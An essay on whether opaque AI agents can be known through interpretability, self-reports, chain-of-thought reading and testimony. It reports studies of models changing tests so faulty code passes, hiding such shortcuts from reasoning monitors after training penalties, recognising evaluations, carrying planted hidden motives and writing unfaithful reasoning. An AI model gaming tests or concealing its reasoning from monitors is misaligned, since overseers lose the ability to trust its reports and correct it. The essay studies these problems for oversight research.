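An opaque computation can still be useful. Physicists rely on simulations that run huge numbers of random trials, which nobody follows step by step. According to Schliesser, Humphreys realised about thirty years ago that the same might be true of neural networks. However, physicists can often check a simulation against an experiment or a simpler problem with a known answer. For an inscrutable agent, the check we most want is against its behaviour in situations that haven't happened yet.

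The philosopher Christopher Cherniak applied a similar thought to the mind in "Undebuggability and Cognitive Science" (1988). He asked what a program that reproduced the whole human mind would be like, and whether its makers could ever verify that it was correct. He argued that it would be enormous and full of branches, and that it would rely on quick methods that sometimes give wrong answers, because perfect methods would take a brain far too long.

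Branches make exhaustive checking hopeless. A program that makes 100 independent yes-or-no choices can run in 2<sup>100</sup> ways, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years.

Programmers avoid this by dividing a program into parts and checking each part separately. Cherniak thought the mind's program would be hard to divide this way, because almost anything a person believes can affect how they think about almost anything else. The quick methods also make errors harder to interpret. If the program makes a mistake in arithmetic, its makers have to decide whether they have found a fault or a faithful copy of a human weakness.

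Cherniak's argument is about checking the whole program, and it leaves open whether the makers could rule out particular faults. It also doesn't show that minds are beyond science, since programmers understand a good deal about how large commercial programs work even though nobody has checked every path through one. But programmers wrote those programs and can usually say what each part is for, whereas nobody starts with that knowledge of a neural network, because nobody wrote its parameters.

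### Seeing the parts without understanding them

The operator in Turing's chess experiment had every rule on paper and carried out every step, but he might still have been unable to explain why the program had moved its bishop. Researchers who study neural networks are in a similar position. They can see every artificial neuron, connection and number that passes between neurons, but working out what any of it does is hard.

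*God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a short history of attempts to find concepts inside neural networks. Researchers first looked for neurons that each stood for one concept, such as one that was active whenever the text was about cats, but didn't find them. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", while 1 and 3 together mean "chair". This would explain how a network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons, since 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs. By 2025 the results looked much less clear. Different teams mapped the same network and got different maps, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to God.

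In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued that the first approach had failed mainly because of bad tools. One well-known neuron in an image network responds both to foxes' faces and to the fronts of cars, which looks arbitrary. Cammarata noticed that it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and concluded that it detects pointed things. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and found one main meaning for about 70 per cent of them. In 2023 he had managed to interpret only 1.7 per cent of the model's neurons.

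For a larger and more recent model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. *I Can See Everything*, which quotes this estimate, calls the work a real contribution but warns that the figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 1.7 per cent.

Even if Cammarata is right, we could know what every part of a network means and still not know what the whole network will do. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objects that the neuron for pointed things could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example is silly, but the objection is sound, because what a neuron does can depend on which other neurons fire with it.

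Researchers can also see meaning that isn't there. In 2009 some neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis, which found brain activity related to the people's emotions. The analysis made so many comparisons that some were bound to show a match by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. It recommends testing every explanation against specific alternatives, because an explanation that fits a random network equally well tells us nothing about the trained one.

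Two of the leading research teams have scaled back their aims. Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks during 2025 and turned to problems it could make progress on directly. Anthropic's team described a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into ordinary language is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such translations, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

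### Translating a model's activity into English

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to make these translations. While a language model reads a text, its state at any point is a long list of numbers, h. The method trains two further copies of the model:

1. The first copy receives h and writes a few paragraphs of English.
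2. The second copy receives only the English and tries to reconstruct h. Call its attempt ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make ĥ closer to h.

Like R² in the Fragile Families Challenge, the score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for guessing the average every time. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the English preserved much of the information in the numbers.

One test used a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model began the second, the translation already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the translation, converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's state. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with a word other than "rabbit", most often "mouse" or "house". This is better evidence than a plausible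 translation alone, because it shows that the state affected what the model wrote next.

The method may also help show when an agent recognises a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the translations contained signs that the model was treating its situation as a test on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular set of programming exercises, compared with under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations with users. Nobody can check these figures against what the model "believed", but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, as expected, the signs became rarer when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic.

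In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive that led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated investigator had to work out the motive without seeing the data used to instil it. It succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the translations, and less than 3 per cent of the time with other tools.

This is a clear improvement, but the investigator still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. Suppose we think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an inspection would detect an existing motive 15 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 8.6 per cent. Finding a motive is therefore much more informative than finding nothing, just as failing a test that the agent can recognise is more informative than passing it.

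### Identifying a state and describing it

The translations sometimes contain falsehoods. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text the model had read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the general theme is usually right even if the details are wrong, so they look for themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

The training may be part of the cause, because it rewards English that lets the second copy recover the numbers, whether or not the English is true. In the same way, a library's shelf mark picks out one book from thousands without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar system whose translations could be used to pick out the right state from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Yet simple statistical classifiers, applied directly to the numbers, were better at sorting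 the same states into categories. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) mainly criticises the method because its translations can identify a state without describing what is in it.

False wording can even help the reconstruction. The two copies train together, so if the first always writes "king" when the text is about a river, the second can learn to read "king" as "river". *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested this in an artificial setting where the truth was known exactly, and pairs of copies regularly developed such private codes. A high reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that any one sentence is true. The test doesn't show how common these codes are in Anthropic's system, whose copies start by learning to summarise real text.

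A more general difficulty is that the translator is itself a language model, and no easier to understand than the model it translates. Schliesser describes the same problem in government. A ruler who can't keep track of a whole population appoints officials to do it, and then needs a way to keep track of the officials.

Inspecting an agent's internals can be useful even when the inspection is incomplete. Smith and colleagues report that Anthropic's usual alignment tests measured no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that the model had become much better at recognising the tests. When researchers found a pattern of internal activity connected with this recognition and subtracted it during the tests, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 per cent of the time. The researchers didn't need a full theory of the model to do this. The result also partly answers Arvan, because the internal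 evidence was finite, like the evidence from the tests, but exposed a fault that the tests alone had missed.

### When an agent's own account is evidence

Asking an agent why it acted is easier than inspecting its internal states. If the friend at lunch says they ordered the soup because they were cold, we usually believe them. An account like this is evidence about the agent only if the agent has some access to its own states and reports them honestly. Either condition can fail without the other, because people can be sincerely wrong about their motives or lie about motives they know well.

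Language models seem to have limited access to their own internal processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which researchers inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's internal activity, and the model could sometimes identify it. This is a good test because the researchers know the right answer and it doesn't appear in the text. *AI Safety at the Frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes evidence that models have a small "workspace" of concepts that they can put into words and use to reason in several steps, while other processing is more automatic. If that is right, even an honest model could report only part of what it does. The same is true of people, since hardly anyone can explain how they recognise a face.

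Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives observers another kind of account. It might be better evidence than an answer to "Why did you do that?", because the model uses the text to work out the problem. Similarly, a chess player who needs pencil and paper to calculate will leave most of the calculation on the paper.

But a model's written reasoning doesn't record everything that affects its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers put hints in test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Later researchers showed that this measure is too harsh, because a hint can shape the written steps without the model naming it. For some models,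 more than half of the explanations that had failed this test were acceptable by other measures.

### What happens when training punishes candour

Google discovered by accident how training can damage this evidence. Some models learn shortcuts for earning a good mark without doing the task, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers.

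By the end of the run, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them had risen from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, while words connected with cheating had become 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. Judged by the reasoning alone, the penalty would have seemed to work. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Features that usually accompany shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in the answers. In a similar run where the reasoning was not used to decide the penalty, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

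This was one small run that didn't lead to a product, but the comparison makes the penalty the likely cause. The model needn't have planned to deceive. The penalty made certain words rarer without making the behaviour rarer. Punishing a child for owning up can have the same result. Google says it avoids training models directly against the programs that monitor their reasoning, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*.

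In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models are bad at shaping their written reasoning on request, which is reassuring because it suggests that they would also find it hard to hide things there. However, by November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) had found, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that some standard ways of improving models give them more control over this text, while others help them solve problems without writing anything down. They expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Lindsey gives the recent example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

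Reading an agent's reasoning can also make its violations harder to detect. Exame reports a simulation by Britain's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's actions for violations. The checker missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it could also read the reasoning behind them. Nobody has explained why, and other researchers have found cases where reading the reasoning helps. The institute suspects that models from the same family share blind spots. The excuses in the reasoning may also have persuaded the checker.

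### Can a machine testify?

So far the question has been whether an AI's account is accurate. The philosophers Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, think something else is missing as well. They take from the American philosopher Robert Brandom the idea that to assert something is to take on a commitment. If I tell you the house is on fire, you can ask how I know, blame me if I'm wrong and expect me to leave the building. A two-year-old who wanders in and announces that the house is on fire, with no thought of leaving, hasn't really claimed anything. From this they argue:

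1. An assertion is an act for which the speaker is responsible.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
3. So machines can't make assertions, and their output isn't testimony.

Sparrow and Flenady think the output can still be useful. Brandom's example is a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a light sensor. But we draw that conclusion ourselves, and we can't blame the parrot if it is false. A person has to vouch for a machine's words before anyone can rely on them as a reason. That person needn't understand how the machine works. It may be enough that they have watched it for a long time and that other people have grounds to trust their judgment.

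The second step is the one open to dispute. Sparrow and Flenady defend it by saying that we couldn't make sense of a machine feeling remorse or suffering a punishment, though they stress that any other reason for accepting it would do. They also see reason to doubt that ChatGPT has the concept of red at all, because it can sometimes produce the sentence that red things are coloured but can't stop at a red light. A driverless taxi, however, does stop at red lights. They could reply that the taxi still can't be held responsible when it fails to stop, and for now that seems right, since we would blame the company.

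Someone who only wants to predict an agent might not care whether its words count as testimony, but would still need evidence that they are reliable. People can rely on a smoke alarm, which can't testify either, because someone has tested that type of alarm with smoke. There is usually no comparable test for an AI's account of its own aims. Researchers can check the account when they have planted the aim themselves, as in Anthropic's experiment, but they then have to hope that it is equally accurate about aims that nobody planted.

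### How we know other people

We come to know our friends quite well without looking at their brains, and experiments that tried to read decisions from brain scans suggest that looking wouldn't yet help much. As Schliesser says, people are often opaque to each other and even to themselves. So opacity alone can't make an agent unknowable. Whether we can know an artificial agent depends on whether the things we rely on to know people are also available with it.

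We rely partly on our physical similarity to understand each other. I know what makes me wince, and your body is much like mine, so I have some idea what your wincing means. Sparrow and Flenady think this reliance goes very deep. We tell remorse from mere irritation at the consequences by a person's face and tone of voice, and they doubt that the distinction would mean anything for something that looked like a filing cabinet. That may be too strong, since researchers could look for differences in a machine's internal activity instead. But the resemblance between a language model's words and ours is weaker evidence of similar inner states than the resemblance between two people's words, because the model learned from human writing and would sound like us whether or not anything similar was going on inside.

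Long acquaintance carries over better. Researchers can put a model in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail at a time, which they couldn't do with a person. What they learn about one copy also applies to every other copy with the same instructions and circumstances. But a company may replace the model within months, and researchers then have to relearn some of what they knew. We also learn most about people's honesty when honesty is against their interests and they think no one is watching, and examiners may never see an agent that recognises tests in those conditions.

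With people we can also rely on accountability. A plumber who lies about a leak may lose customers, friends or a court case, so we can often trust one we have only just met. A model has no reputation of its own to protect. Developers can penalise it in training, but Google's accident shows that the penalty may only teach it to keep quiet. The company that sells the model does have customers and a reputation to lose, and a court can make it pay, so we have a reason to trust what it says it has checked. But it can't honestly vouch for aims that its own researchers have no reliable way to find.
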